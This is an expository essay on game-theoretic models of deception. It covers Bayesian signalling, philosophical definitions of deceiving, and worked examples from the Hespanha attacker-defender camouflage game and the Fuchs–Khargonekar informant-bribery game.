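# Deception between agents: models of manipulating an opponent's beliefs, and how they differ from models of learning about an opponent

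## Beliefs, signals and what counts as deception

In strategic deception, one party in a contest deliberately controls what another learns. Examples include an army setting up dummy tanks, a company planting fake servers in its network to waste intruders' time, and a poker player betting heavily on a worthless hand. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has several models of such contests. The deceiver is the player who controls or distorts what another player learns, to its own advantage. The observer is the player whose beliefs the deceiver manipulates.

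The models disagree about how much deception can achieve, and much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the observer knows of the manipulation. An attacker who knows that half the tanks in such fields are dummies is much harder to deceive than one who has never heard of dummy tanks.

A small example introduces the basic tools. A defender has two targets, A and B, of equal worth. One is strong, meaning well defended, and the other is weak. Only the defender knows which is which. The attacker can strike once, and scores 1 for hitting the weak target and 0 for hitting the strong one. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, so the game is zero-sum.

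### Types and the shared lottery

A player's private information is usually called its type. Here, the defender's type is which target is strong. The economist Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, thought that game theory had made little progress on contests against opponents of unknown type because they involve an infinite regress. The attacker's choice depends on what it thinks the defender's payoffs are, on what it thinks the defender believes about the attacker's payoffs, and so on without end.

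Harsanyi dealt with beliefs about beliefs by adding a move at the start of the game. Before anyone acts, "nature" holds a lottery that draws a type for each player. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the odds. A type includes all of a player's private information, including how much it knows about the others, so one probability distribution can replace the whole hierarchy of beliefs. In Harsanyi's example, two competing firms don't know each other's costs or how much the other has found out. Four random draws, two for the costs and two for the knowledge, turn this into an ordinary game in which the players know all the rules but did not see some of the opening moves.

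The lottery model requires every player to know the same odds. Harsanyi saw that this could fail, and extended the theory to players whose beliefs do not fit a single lottery. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* also covers exploiting an opponent's erroneous beliefs. So from the start, the theory considered what the observer knows. In the two-target example, the lottery makes A strong with probability 0.5, and both sides know this probability.

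### Bayes' rule on two targets

Suppose the attacker also has a listening post that can pick up radar at A. The post detects radar with probability 0.8 if A is strong and 0.4 if A is weak, because even a poorly defended site runs some equipment. The post's report is a signal. The information structure is the rule that gives the probability of each report for each hidden fact (here, the pair 0.8 and 0.4).

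In 100 such contests the expected counts are these:

| | Radar heard | No radar heard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is strong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A is weak | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hidden fact after a signal, called the posterior. It equals the fact's prior probability times the probability of the signal given that fact, divided by the overall probability of the signal. After radar, the attacker's posterior belief that A is strong is (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.6, or about 0.67. After silence, it is (0.5 × 0.2) / 0.4, or 0.25.

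The average of the posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, equals the prior: 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5. This always holds, because the cells of a row add up to the row's total. Conversely, for any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, some information structure produces it. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (2020) calls this result by its usual name, the Splitting Lemma, and credits it to Blackwell and to Aumann and Maschler.

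With the listening post, the attacker strikes B if it hears radar and A if it hears nothing. It hits the weak target in 40 + 30 = 70 contests out of 100, compared with 50 without the post.

Suppose the defender installs a dummy transmitter at A and runs it in some of the contests in which A is weak. If this raises the probability of radar at a weak A from 0.4 to 0.6, the attacker's success rate drops to 60 percent. If it raises the probability to 0.8, the success rate drops to 50 percent. Radar is then equally likely whether A is weak or strong, so the attacker's belief stays at 0.5 and the listening post provides no useful information.

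So far the attacker has been assumed to know about the dummy. Suppose instead that the attacker doesn't, and that the defender now silences the real radar whenever A is strong and runs the dummy whenever A is weak. An attacker who still trusts the old figures hits the strong target every time, so no deception could work better. But an attacker who knows the new rule can infer from the same signals which target is weak, and hits it every time.

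The averaging property alone does not catch every way an observer can be misled on average. If the defender swaps the two probabilities, the post hears radar 0.4 of the time when A is strong and 0.8 of the time when A is weak. An attacker who trusts the old figures still holds beliefs that average 0.5, but it succeeds in only 30 contests out of 100 because its belief after each signal is wrong. In the 60 contests with radar, for example, it believes A is strong with probability two thirds, but A is strong in only a third of them. An observer who knows the deceiver's strategy cannot make this mistake, because its belief after each signal matches how often the fact is true when that signal appears. Deception can therefore make beliefs false on average only if the observer is mistaken about the strategy. Against an observer who knows the strategy, deception has to work by making signals less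 useful.

A deceiver can still gain a lot from an observer who makes no mistakes in reasoning, provided their interests are not exactly opposed. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both start from a 30 percent chance of guilt, so without evidence the judge always acquits. The prosecutor chooses an investigation and must report its result honestly. The best choice incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminating result occurs 60 percent of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) and raises the probability of guilt to exactly 0.5, so the judge convicts. The conviction rate rises from zero to 60 percent, even though the judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions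 and her beliefs still average 0.3, as they must. Her verdicts are right 70 percent of the time with or without the investigation, so all the benefit goes to the prosecutor.

In a zero-sum game, the deceiver gains only what the observer loses. An observer who knows the signalling rule can ignore the signal, so the deceiver can do no better than make it worthless. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) report this outcome in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* for an older family of zero-sum "deception games", in which optimal play distorts the signal until the observer learns nothing from it.

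### Why the observer would know the strategy

The assumption that the attacker knows the defender's plan without being told it comes from the idea of equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose there is no listening post and the defender chooses which of the two targets to strengthen. A defender who always picks A will lose B as soon as the attacker catches on. The defender does better with a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. The best one here is to toss a coin. The attacker then scores 0.5 on average whatever it does, and it can guarantee itself 0.5 by tossing its own coin, so 0.5 is the value of the game, the expected payoff when both sides play optimally. With the listening post, at its original 0.8 and 0.4, the value rises to two thirds. The defender now strengthens A only a third of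 the time, because strength at A is easier to detect. The defender could announce these odds without doing any worse, since even an attacker who knows them can't average more than two thirds.

When one player moves first and the other sees a signal before replying, the standard solution is the perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception*, state it for a signalling game, in which an informed player sends a message and an uninformed one responds. It has three conditions:

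1. Each type of the informed player sends the message that serves it best, given how the other will respond.
2. The uninformed player's response to each message is the best one given its beliefs.
3. Those beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from the prior and from the informed player's actual strategy. For a message that the strategy never sends, Bayes' rule has nothing to divide by, and any belief will do.

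In the earlier example, a coin toss decides which target is strong. If the defender can choose freely whether radar sounds at A, sounding it only when A is strong is not an equilibrium. The attacker would strike B on radar and A on silence, and win every time, so a defender with a strong A would switch the radar off to draw the strike onto A. Theorists call this arrangement separating because the message gives away the defender's type. Running the radar in both cases can be an equilibrium, called a pooling equilibrium. The attacker's belief stays at 0.5, so it tosses a coin to choose a target. If it would also toss a coin after an unexpected silence, the defender has no reason to change anything. Between these two cases are partially pooling equilibria, in which messages leave the observer better informed but still unsure.

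The third condition assumes that the observer knows the other agent's true strategy and uses it when applying Bayes' rule. Models in which the observer assumes a wrong strategy or follows a fixed rule of thumb drop this condition, so the claims above about averages no longer apply.

### Competing definitions

In the pooling equilibrium, the attacker ends up with the same belief it started with, which raises the question of whether the defender has deceived it or only left it uncertain.

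Philosophers have mostly defined deception narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Showing something false qualifies, but it is less clear that hiding something true does. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted hiding the truth as "negative deception", which would include hiding part of a newspaper so that somebody never learns of an earthquake. James Mahon, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, objects that ignorance is different from error, as not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from believing that it is Riga. Security researchers tend not to make this distinction. Zhang and colleagues group sending attackers false information with obscuring valuable data.

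*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) makes the narrow view testable against behaviour. It starts from the philosopher Thomas Carson's definition, on which deceiving means intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. In the formal version, the deceiver intends to bring about the observer's decision, the observer believes something false, and the deceiver does not believe it. The intention here attaches to the observer's decision, whereas in Carson's definition it attaches to the false belief. An agent "believes" a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim to be true and would act differently if it knew the claim to be false. The definition excludes accidents, so a submarine that honestly reports the position of a minefield over a noisy line has not deceived a crew that mishears the report.

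Their main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and chooses whether to defend or retreat. It earns 2 if the opponent doesn't attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which for a weak signaller means retreating. In the equilibrium they study, the opponent attacks only those who retreat. A weak signaller would therefore earn 1 by retreating and 2 by defending, so both types defend and the opponent never attacks. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) explains the test for intention: if the opponent were certain not to attack anyway, the weak signaller would return to the honest policy of retreating, so it must be bluffing to prevent an attack.

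Nine in ten signallers in this game are strong, so the opponent is right to stay put. Ward and colleagues still count the opponent as deceived whenever the signaller is weak, because their definition applies to each case separately. The averaging property therefore does not rule out deception in this sense.

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, also works case by case, but compares messages with one another. A message is deceptive if some other available message would have left the observer closer to the truth. When there are only two possible facts, this means the observer gives the true one a lower probability than they would have after another message. Suppose A is weak and the defender runs the dummy transmitter. The attacker now gives a probability of 0.67 to A being strong, compared with 0.25 after silence. Sobel counts this as deception even if the attacker knows exactly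 how often the defender runs the dummy transmitter when A is weak. Sobel quotes Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani for the opposite position, that false beliefs are "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis". Both sides would compute the same 0.67, but Sobel calls a belief false if it is far from the truth in this contest, while the other three call it false if it fails to match the frequencies across many contests.

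Under Sobel's definition, an observer whose beliefs do not respond to messages cannot be deceived. Oddly, this means that the defender in the pooling equilibrium deceives nobody, even though it has made the listening post worthless and could not do better. Ward and colleagues (2022) preferred a broader definition that includes omissions and denying someone access to information.

A bluff in poker illustrates the disagreement. Suppose strong and weak hands are equally common, and a player bets heavily on 80 percent of strong hands and 40 percent of weak ones. An opponent who knows these habits assigns a probability of 0.67 to a strong hand after a heavy bet, which is accurate across all heavy bets. If the hand is weak and the opponent folds, the bluff passes Ward and colleagues' test, because the opponent acted as though the hand were strong and would have called if it had known the hand was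 weak. Ward and colleagues' all-or-nothing notion of belief does not fit well with an opponent who sometimes calls at random, and they concede that a continuous measure might be more precise. Sobel's approach avoids this problem, and Sobel finds that an informed player who randomizes in the equilibrium of a zero-sum game is nearly always bluffing.

Camouflage is harder to classify. A pilot who looks down at a netted gun battery and concludes that the field is empty has a false belief, while one who never thinks about the field only lacks a true one. Mahon would call the second case keeping someone in the dark. Sobel's comparison covers both cases, provided that removing the net would have left the pilot better informed. An insect shaped like a leaf doesn't meet any definition of deception that requires intention, and arguably doesn't meet Sobel's either, because it cannot look any other way.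 The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* adds the case of a predator that copies its prey's mating signal. Once the prey have adapted, the signal is as likely to come from a predator as from a mate, so it does not change their beliefs, like the dummy transmitter at 0.8. Some philosophers accept that the signal is then no longer deceptive, which is consistent but hard to believe.

A true statement can count as deception under any of the definitions here, because none requires the deceiver to say anything false. When Bill Clinton said "There is no improper relationship", the present tense may have kept the sentence true while inviting people to believe that there had never been one. The remark was deceptive if people drew that wrong conclusion. Whether they do depends on what they know about the speaker. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller named Pavel truthfully tells the distrustful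 Trofim that he is going to Pinsk, so that Trofim will conclude he is going to Minsk. This works because Trofim expects a lie. If Trofim had known Pavel's strategy, he would have gone to Pinsk.

A deceiver chooses its actions to shape what others learn about it, while an active learner does so to shape what it learns about others.

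## Showing some defenders and hiding others: the attacker-defender game of Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak

Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak (2000), in *Deception in Non-Cooperative Games with Partial Information*, studied a defender who can let an attacker see some of its forces while hiding the rest. The attacker knows that the defender may do this, how good its own sensors are and, in equilibrium, how often the defender deceives. They worked out whether deception can still benefit the defender against such an attacker. Palafox, Milzman and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Information Gathering in Two-Player Noncooperative Games*, cite the paper as an exception in a literature that mostly takes what the players can observe as given.

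The defender divides three units between two targets, A and B, and the attacker attacks one target. The attacker's cost depends on how many units are there: 0 for none, c1 for one, c2 for two and 1 for all three, with 0 < c1 ≤ c2 < 1. The game is zero-sum, and the attacker tries to minimize this cost.

The two constants describe how well a small defence works. With c1 = 0.4 and c2 = 0.8, two units are nearly as effective as three, but with c1 = 0.2 and c2 = 0.4, only a concentrated defence does much damage.

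### No information

Suppose first that the attacker sees nothing. The defender can put all three units at one target (a 3-0 layout) or split them (a 2-1 layout). An attacker who chooses a target by coin toss loses 1/2 on average against any 3-0 layout and (c1 + c2)/2 against any 2-1 layout. The defender picks the layout with the higher average and tosses a coin to decide which target gets more units. Neither side can do better, so the value of the game is the larger of (c1 + c2)/2 and 1/2.

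When the costs are 0.4 and 0.8, the defender splits its units and the value of the game is 0.6. When the costs are 0.2 and 0.4, it keeps them together and the value is 0.5.

### Full control of the signal

Now let the defender reveal the position of one unit if it wants to. The attacker sees any unit the defender shows and no others. Hespanha and colleagues leave out showing two or three units, which they say would never help. This gives the defender ten pure strategies and the attacker eight, most of which fall into named groups:

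| Player | Policy | What the player does |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | No-information | Hides every unit, in any layout |
| Defender | Disclosure | Shows a unit at the better-defended target |
| Defender | Deception | Uses a 2-1 layout and shows the lone unit at the weaker target |
| Attacker | Blind | Strikes a target fixed in advance, whatever it sees |
| Attacker | Naive | Avoids the target where it sees a unit |
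| Attacker | Counter-deception | Strikes the target where it sees a unit |

In its two remaining strategies, the attacker picks one target if it sees no units and the other if it sees a unit anywhere. A 3-0 layout has no deceptive version, because the defender can show only real units and the weaker target has none.

Deception always works against a naive attacker. The attacker sees the lone unit, goes to the other target and meets two units there, at a cost of 0.8 in the first example. But an attacker who understands the game can ignore what it sees and choose a target by tossing a coin, which limits its average cost to the larger of (c1 + c2)/2 and 1/2. The defender can guarantee itself the same amount by hiding all its units. The value of the game is therefore the same as when the attacker has no information, so the defender gains nothing from full control of the signal.

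When c1 + c2 > 1, the game also has an equilibrium in which the attacker does not ignore the signal. The defender always shows a unit, half the time at the stronger target and half the time at the weaker one, and the attacker uses the naive and counter-deception policies with equal probability. The attacker therefore learns nothing from a visible unit about which target is weaker, and the value is again (c1 + c2)/2.

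### Sensors that sometimes see through camouflage

In the paper's third version, a shown unit may escape detection and a hidden one may be found. The attacker's sensors report, separately for each target, whether they have detected anything there. Let χ(n, s) be the probability of a detection at a target with n units, s of them shown. Most of the analysis needs only that χ never falls when n or s rises, but the paper also offers a specific formula:

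χ(n, s) = 1 − (1 − p)^s (1 − q)^(n−s)

Here p is the probability of detecting a shown unit and q the probability of detecting a hidden one, with q ≤ p. The sensors detect no defenders at a target only if they miss every unit there. Setting p = q = 0 gives the game without information, and p = 1 with q = 0 gives the game with full control.

Hespanha and colleagues call the sensors reliable if they are at least as likely to detect two hidden units as one shown unit, that is, if χ(2,0) ≥ χ(1,1). Under the formula this means 2q − q² ≥ p. If p is 0.8, the sensors become reliable once q reaches about 0.55.

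The paper's main result, Theorem 1, gives an equilibrium for each of three cases. The quantity e = (c2 − c1)(χ(2,0) − χ(1,1)) is never negative when the sensors are reliable. In every case a coin toss decides which target gets more units.

1. If the sensors are reliable, the attacker plays naively, and tosses a coin if it detects units at both targets or at neither. The defender always uses the deceptive 2-1 layout, unless 1 − χ(3,0) ≥ c1 + c2 − e, in which case it hides all three units at one target. The value is half the larger of 1 − χ(3,0) and c1 + c2 − e.
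2. If the sensors are unreliable and c1 + c2 ≥ 1, the attacker ignores them and tosses a coin. The defender uses a 2-1 layout, hiding everything with probability (χ(1,1) − χ(2,0)) / (χ(1,1) − χ(1,0)) and otherwise showing the lone unit. The value is (c1 + c2)/2.
3. If the sensors are unreliable and c1 + c2 < 1, the attacker plays naively with probability (1 − c1 − c2) / (χ(3,0) − e) and otherwise tosses a coin. The defender hides all three units at one target with probability e / (e − χ(3,0)) and otherwise uses the deceptive 2-1 layout. The value is 1/2 − (1 − c1 − c2)χ(3,0) / (2(χ(3,0) − e)).

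### Deceiving just often enough

Suppose that c1 = 0.4, c2 = 0.8, p = 0.8 and q = 0.3. The sensors detect the stronger target, which has two hidden units, with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. They detect the weaker target with probability 0.8 if the defender shows the lone unit and 0.3 if it does not. The sensors are therefore unreliable, and c1 + c2 is above 1.

If the defender never showed the lone unit, a detection would point to the stronger target. If it always did, a detection would point to the weaker one. Somewhere in between, a detection is equally likely at either. Let d be the probability that the defender shows the lone unit. The condition is

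d × χ(1,1) + (1 − d) × χ(1,0) = χ(2,0)

which gives d = (χ(2,0) − χ(1,0)) / (χ(1,1) − χ(1,0)). With the formula for χ this simplifies to q(1 − q)/(p − q), or 0.21/0.5 = 0.42. The sensors then detect the weaker target with probability 0.42 × 0.8 + 0.58 × 0.3 = 0.51, the same as the stronger one. Whatever they report, the attacker's belief stays at 0.5.

A naive attacker hits the weaker target with probability 1/2 plus half the difference between the two detection probabilities (stronger minus weaker). A counter-deceptive attacker does so with probability 1/2 minus half that difference. From this one can work out what other rates of deception would bring the defender:

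| How often the defender shows the lone unit | Detection at stronger target | Detection at weaker target | Attacker's best policy | Expected cost to attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.51 | 0.30 | Naive | 0.558 |
| 42 percent of the time | 0.51 | 0.51 | Any | 0.600 |
| Always | 0.51 | 0.80 | Counter-deception | 0.542 |

If the attacker knows that the defender always deceives, the defender does worse than if it never deceived. If the attacker instead trusted its sensors, constant deception would raise the attacker's cost to 0.658.

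At the 42 percent rate, the attacker has no reason to prefer one policy over another. The theorem still has it toss a coin, because if it favoured naive play, the defender would start showing the lone unit every time.

The formula for d also shows why deception is useless under full control. The defender deceives to cancel what the sensors would otherwise reveal. When q is zero, hidden units reveal nothing, so d is zero too. With p at 0.8, d rises to 0.13 when q is 0.1 and to 0.83 when q is 0.5, and it reaches 1 at the point where the sensors become reliable.

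Kuhle (2024), in *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, found the same balance in a different game. Two players each prepare one of two actions and get a noisy report on what the other is preparing. One player wins if the actions match, the other if they differ. A player can also send out a decoy, such as an inflatable tank. With some probability, the opponent then gets a report of the decoy instead of the real report, and cannot tell which it has received.

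Suppose real reports are right 75 percent of the time. If decoys replace half of these reports, a player should make three quarters of its decoys misleading, which lowers the overall accuracy to 50 percent. If decoys replace every report, half of them should be truthful. If they replace fewer than a third, even decoys that always mislead cannot bring the accuracy down to 50 percent. For example, if they replace one fifth and all mislead, reports are still right 60 percent of the time. This corresponds to the case of reliable sensors in the 2000 paper, where the defender deceives constantly and the attacker still learns something.

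The cancellation in the 2000 paper works partly because its sensors give only yes-or-no reports. If q is 0.3, a sensor that counted units would detect both hidden units at the stronger target 9 percent of the time, and the weaker target could never produce that reading, however the defender randomizes.

### When the sensors are reliable

If q rises to 0.6 and the costs stay the same, the sensors detect two hidden units with probability 0.84 and one shown unit with probability 0.8. Even if the defender always shows the lone unit, a detection is still slightly more likely at the stronger target. The naive attacker then hits the weaker target 52 percent of the time, and its expected cost is 0.52 × 0.4 + 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.592.

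The defender would do worse if it couldn't show a unit. The sensors would detect the lone hidden unit with probability only 0.6, and the attacker's penalty would be 0.552. Deception recovers most of the defender's loss, even though the attacker knows the defender deceives it every time.

Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, note that in a zero-sum game, manipulating an opponent's information to one's own advantage is equivalent to minimising the value of that information to the opponent. In the attacker-defender game, the value of the sensors is the amount by which they lower the attacker's expected cost. They are worth 0.048 if the defender cannot show anything and 0.008 if it can. With q at 0.3, showing the lone unit at the right rate reduces their value from 0.042 to zero.

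### When the deceptive layout is weak

If q is 0.3 again and the costs fall to c1 = 0.2 and c2 = 0.4, a defender facing an attacker without sensors would keep its units together, and the value would be 0.5. But the sensors have a 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, chance of detecting at least one of three hidden units, and they never detect anything at an empty target. To deceive the attacker, the defender has to move a unit to the weaker target, and an attacker who then chooses by coin toss has an expected cost of only 0.3.

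Two policies on each side settle the outcome. The attacker's expected costs are these:

| | Three hidden units at one target | Deceptive 2-1 layout |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker tosses a coin | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| Attacker plays naively | 0.172 | 0.329 |

The defender mixes its layouts so that both rows give the same average payoff, which means using the deceptive layout 92 percent of the time. The attacker plays naively 56 percent of the time, and the value of the game is about 0.316.

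The defender's loss arises because the sensors make its best layout dangerous to use and the alternative is poor. In a later book chapter, *Application and Value of Deception*, Hespanha instead attributes the loss to the defender limiting its use of deception because 2-1 layouts are bad for it. Hespanha is right about the layouts, but the defender still deceives 92 percent of the time.

The defender could still make the attacker's sensors useless by using only 2-1 layouts and showing the lone unit 42 percent of the time, as before. But its payoff would then be 0.3, so it prefers to leave the attacker some information and get 0.316. *Deception in Differential Games* (Shishika, Von Moll and colleagues, 2024) summarises the 2000 paper as finding that the defender can nullify the attacker's observations, depending on how reliable the detector is. Whether the defender prefers to do so also depends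 on the costs.

Here are the three examples side by side, with p at 0.8 throughout:

| c1, c2 and q | No sensors | Sensors, but the defender cannot show a unit | Sensors, and the defender can show a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.600 | 0.558 | 0.600 |
| 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.552 | 0.592 |
| 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.279 | 0.316 |

Being able to show a unit gains the defender about 0.04 in all three. The three differ in how much damage the sensors do without that option.

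The theorem as printed also lacks a condition. If small defences are weak enough, its formula gives a probability above 1 that the attacker plays naively, as it does with c1 = 0.1, c2 = 0.2 and the same sensors. The attacker then always plays naively, and the defender gives up deception and hides all three units at one target. The game's value is (1 − χ(3,0))/2, or about 0.17.

### How far the assumptions carry

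The most important assumption is that the game is zero-sum. It guarantees that the option to deceive can't hurt the defender, who could always decline to use it and announce its odds openly without loss. That guarantee fails in *When Can the Defender Effectively Deceive Attackers in Security Games?* (Nguyen and Xu, 2022), where the two sides' interests only partly conflict. The defender in that paper patrols many targets and can make the patrols look somewhat heavier or lighter than they are.

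Hiding defenders can help a great deal against attackers who believe what they see. Nguyen and Xu construct games in which a defender with a single patrol and a slight ability to hide it does better than an honest defender with unlimited patrols. Hiding a little protection lures the attacker to a target where the defender wants to be attacked.

If the attacker reasons all the way to equilibrium, the defender does worse than if it had patrolled openly, while the attacker does just as well. Open patrols let the defender commit to a schedule that influences the attacker's choice. The defender loses that influence once the attacker knows that appearances may be false. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) describe earlier work in which truthful disclosure was never worse than secrecy in a model without private information, but secrecy or deception could be strictly better for a defender who had private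 information.

Assuming that the two targets are worth the same is more of a convenience, although the cancellation depends on it. It lets the defender toss a coin to decide which target to defend more strongly, so the attacker starts from a belief of 0.5 and the defender only has to keep it there. If one target were worth more, the defender would normally want to favour it, and the attacker would know this before consulting any sensor. A defender who privately knows which targets are vulnerable may also reveal them by sending them more units. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* (2018) describes a model by Powell in which the defender avoids this by allocating its resources in the same way however vulnerable the targets are.

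The game is restricted to a single strike, so the defender never has to consider what its current actions will reveal later. In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*, Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026) drop this restriction and let a defender reinforce real and decoy sites step by step while the attacker approaches.

The model also assumes that both players know p and q, but the defender needs this knowledge more. When the defender can and will blank the sensors, an attacker who tosses a coin is safe whatever the detection probabilities are. The defender needs the probabilities to set its rate of deception. If it believes q is 0.3 and keeps its rate at 42 percent when q is really 0.5, the sensors detect the stronger target with probability 0.75 and the weaker with probability 0.63. An attacker who realises this can play naively and lower its cost from 0.6 to about 0.575.

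Unreliable sensors cover two thirds of the possible combinations with q ≤ p, and Hespanha and colleagues argue that this large share makes them likely in practice. But we can infer little from that share about how well real camouflage works against real radar.

Finally, the game attaches no penalty to showing a unit, whereas a real air-defence battery that gives away its position may be easier to destroy or avoid. Davis (2016), in *Deception in Game Theory*, surveyed the field and found that few studies included a penalty for deceiving and none included the risk that an opponent aware of the deception would counter it. The equilibrium in the 2000 paper does protect the defender against an attacker who knows the probabilities it uses, but it leaves out the penalty. Later models include one. In Hespanha and Garagić's *Sensor-Reveal Games*, for example, a fishing vessel that switches off its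 tracking signal to hide illegal fishing also makes itself harder to rescue. In the first example above, the defender with three units gains at most 0.1 by showing the lone unit instead of hiding it, and only against a wholly naive attacker, so any penalty above 0.1 would make it stop deceiving altogether.

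## Paying to corrupt an opponent's informants: the sensor-network games of Fuchs and Khargonekar

In *Games, Deception, and Jones' Lemma*, Fuchs and Khargonekar (2011) study a game in which deception has a cost. They observed that in most earlier work the victim does not know that deception is possible. They named the 2000 attacker-defender game as an exception, but deception in that game is free. In their own game, the observer knows that its sources may be corrupt and what corrupting them costs, and it must decide how far to trust them.

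The deceiver picks an action and a deception tactic. A sensor network, which can be any source of information, then produces a signal whose probability depends on both choices. Both players know these probabilities. The observer sees only the signal and acts on it. The game is zero-sum. The deceiver tries to minimize the payoff, which includes the price of the tactic, and the observer tries to maximize it.

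In the paper's example, a drug trafficker knows that the police are about to raid one of two places, a community centre or his warehouse. The simulations use these payoffs:

| | Police raid the centre | Police raid the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs at the centre | 4 | 3 |
| Drugs at the warehouse | 1 | 5 |

The police do best if they find the drugs at the warehouse, where the trafficker can hardly deny involvement. They do worst if they raid the centre and find nothing, because the public outcry hinders later operations.

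Without informants, the trafficker uses the centre 80 percent of the time. The police then expect 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 from raiding the centre and 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4 from raiding the warehouse. They raid the centre 40 percent of the time, which makes the trafficker indifferent too, so the value of the game is 3.4. If the police always knew where the drugs were, the trafficker would keep them at the centre and the police would get 4. Informants can therefore raise the police's expected payoff by at most 0.6.

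Each of n informants names the right place with probability p. The trafficker can bribe informants, for cd each, to name whichever place he wants. He chooses only how many to bribe, and all the bribed informants must name the same place. The police hear how many informants named each place. A bribe counts as a gain for the police because the trafficker can't spend that money on making drugs.

### Two linear programmes

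Fuchs and Khargonekar solve the game with two linear programmes, one for each player. A linear programme finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum, subject to constraints on other weighted sums.

The trafficker's strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each combination of hiding place and tactic. Suppose the police know the list. For each report they might hear, they work out how much each raid would contribute to their expected payoff and choose the better one. The trafficker wants to minimise the sum of these higher contributions over all reports. Taking the larger of two numbers isn't a linear operation, so the programme instead gives each report an upper bound that must be at least as high as both numbers, and minimises the sum of the bounds.

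The police choose a probability of raiding the centre for each report. Their programme maximises the payoff they can guarantee whatever combination the trafficker picks. The two programmes are duals, so they have the same optimum, which is the value of the game.

This keeps the problem small. With 25 informants, the trafficker has 51 tactics and two hiding places, and so must choose 102 probabilities, while the police can hear 26 different counts. A list of every complete police plan, each assigning one raid to every count, would have more than 67 million entries.

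### Perfect informants and the price of deception

If informants are always right, the trafficker can use the warehouse safely only by bribing all of them to name the centre. If he does this whenever he uses the warehouse, and bribes nobody when he uses the centre, the police always hear every informant name the centre and learn nothing. The game is then the same as the one without informants, except that both warehouse payoffs rise by n·cd, to 1 + n·cd and 5 + n·cd.

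Because the bribes raise both payoffs equally, they don't affect which raid the police prefer. The trafficker still uses the centre 80 percent of the time, and pays for bribes in the other 20 percent:

value = 3.4 + n·cd/5

He could instead conceal the centre by making everyone name the warehouse, but then he would be paying 80 percent of the time.

The police also have to keep the trafficker indifferent between the centre and the warehouse. If they raid the centre with probability b after the unanimous report, he expects to lose 3 + b at the centre and 5 − 4b + n·cd at the warehouse. These are equal when b = (2 + n·cd)/5. When n·cd is 3, b reaches 1 and the value is 4, the same as he would lose without deceiving anyone. Above 3 he stays at the centre and bribes nobody. Deception can save him at most 3, since in a raid on the centre he loses 4 if the drugs are there and 1 if they aren't.

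| Price per informant | Informants | Price of bribing all | Police raid the centre after a unanimous "centre" | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 0.25 | 45 percent | 3.45 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 60 percent | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 3 | 100 percent | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 5 | 100 percent | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 80 percent | 3.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 percent | 4.0 |

As long as the trafficker is willing to pay, everything the police gain over 3.4 comes from the bribes, and this gain depends on the zero-sum assumption. If bribes hurt the trafficker without helping the police, the same strategies would still be an equilibrium, but the police's payoff would stay at 3.4 until the total price passed 3, and then jump to 4.

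The theorem as printed needs one correction, because it has the police raid the centre with the same probability b whatever their informants report. With five informants who each cost 0.2 to bribe, b is 0.6. A trafficker who moved the drugs to the warehouse and bribed nobody would then expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6, which is better for him than 3.6. To deter this, the police must raid the centre at most 35 percent of the time when all five informants report the warehouse. The police never receive such reports in equilibrium, so the value is still 3.6.

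### Informants who make mistakes

A single informant who is right 75 percent of the time would raise the value from 3.4 to about 3.77 if the trafficker couldn't bribe. When a bribe costs 0.2, the value is only 3.43. The trafficker bribes the informant two thirds of the time when he uses the warehouse. When the drugs are at the warehouse, the informant therefore names the centre with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.25 = 0.75, the same as when they are at the centre.

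The deceptive defender in the 2000 game made the attacker's sensors uninformative in the same way, and the attacker could then ignore them. Here the police can't ignore the informant completely, because the trafficker would then stop paying and the reports would become informative again. The police therefore raid the centre 44 percent of the time if the informant names it and 38 percent if the informant names the warehouse, even though the report is worthless.

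Fuchs and Khargonekar solved the linear programmes numerically for 1, 5, 15 and 25 informants, with accuracy ranging from 0.5 to 1. Without bribery, the value rose to 4 as accuracy increased, and it reached 4 at a lower accuracy in larger networks. This is expected, because if five informants are each right 75 percent of the time, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time.

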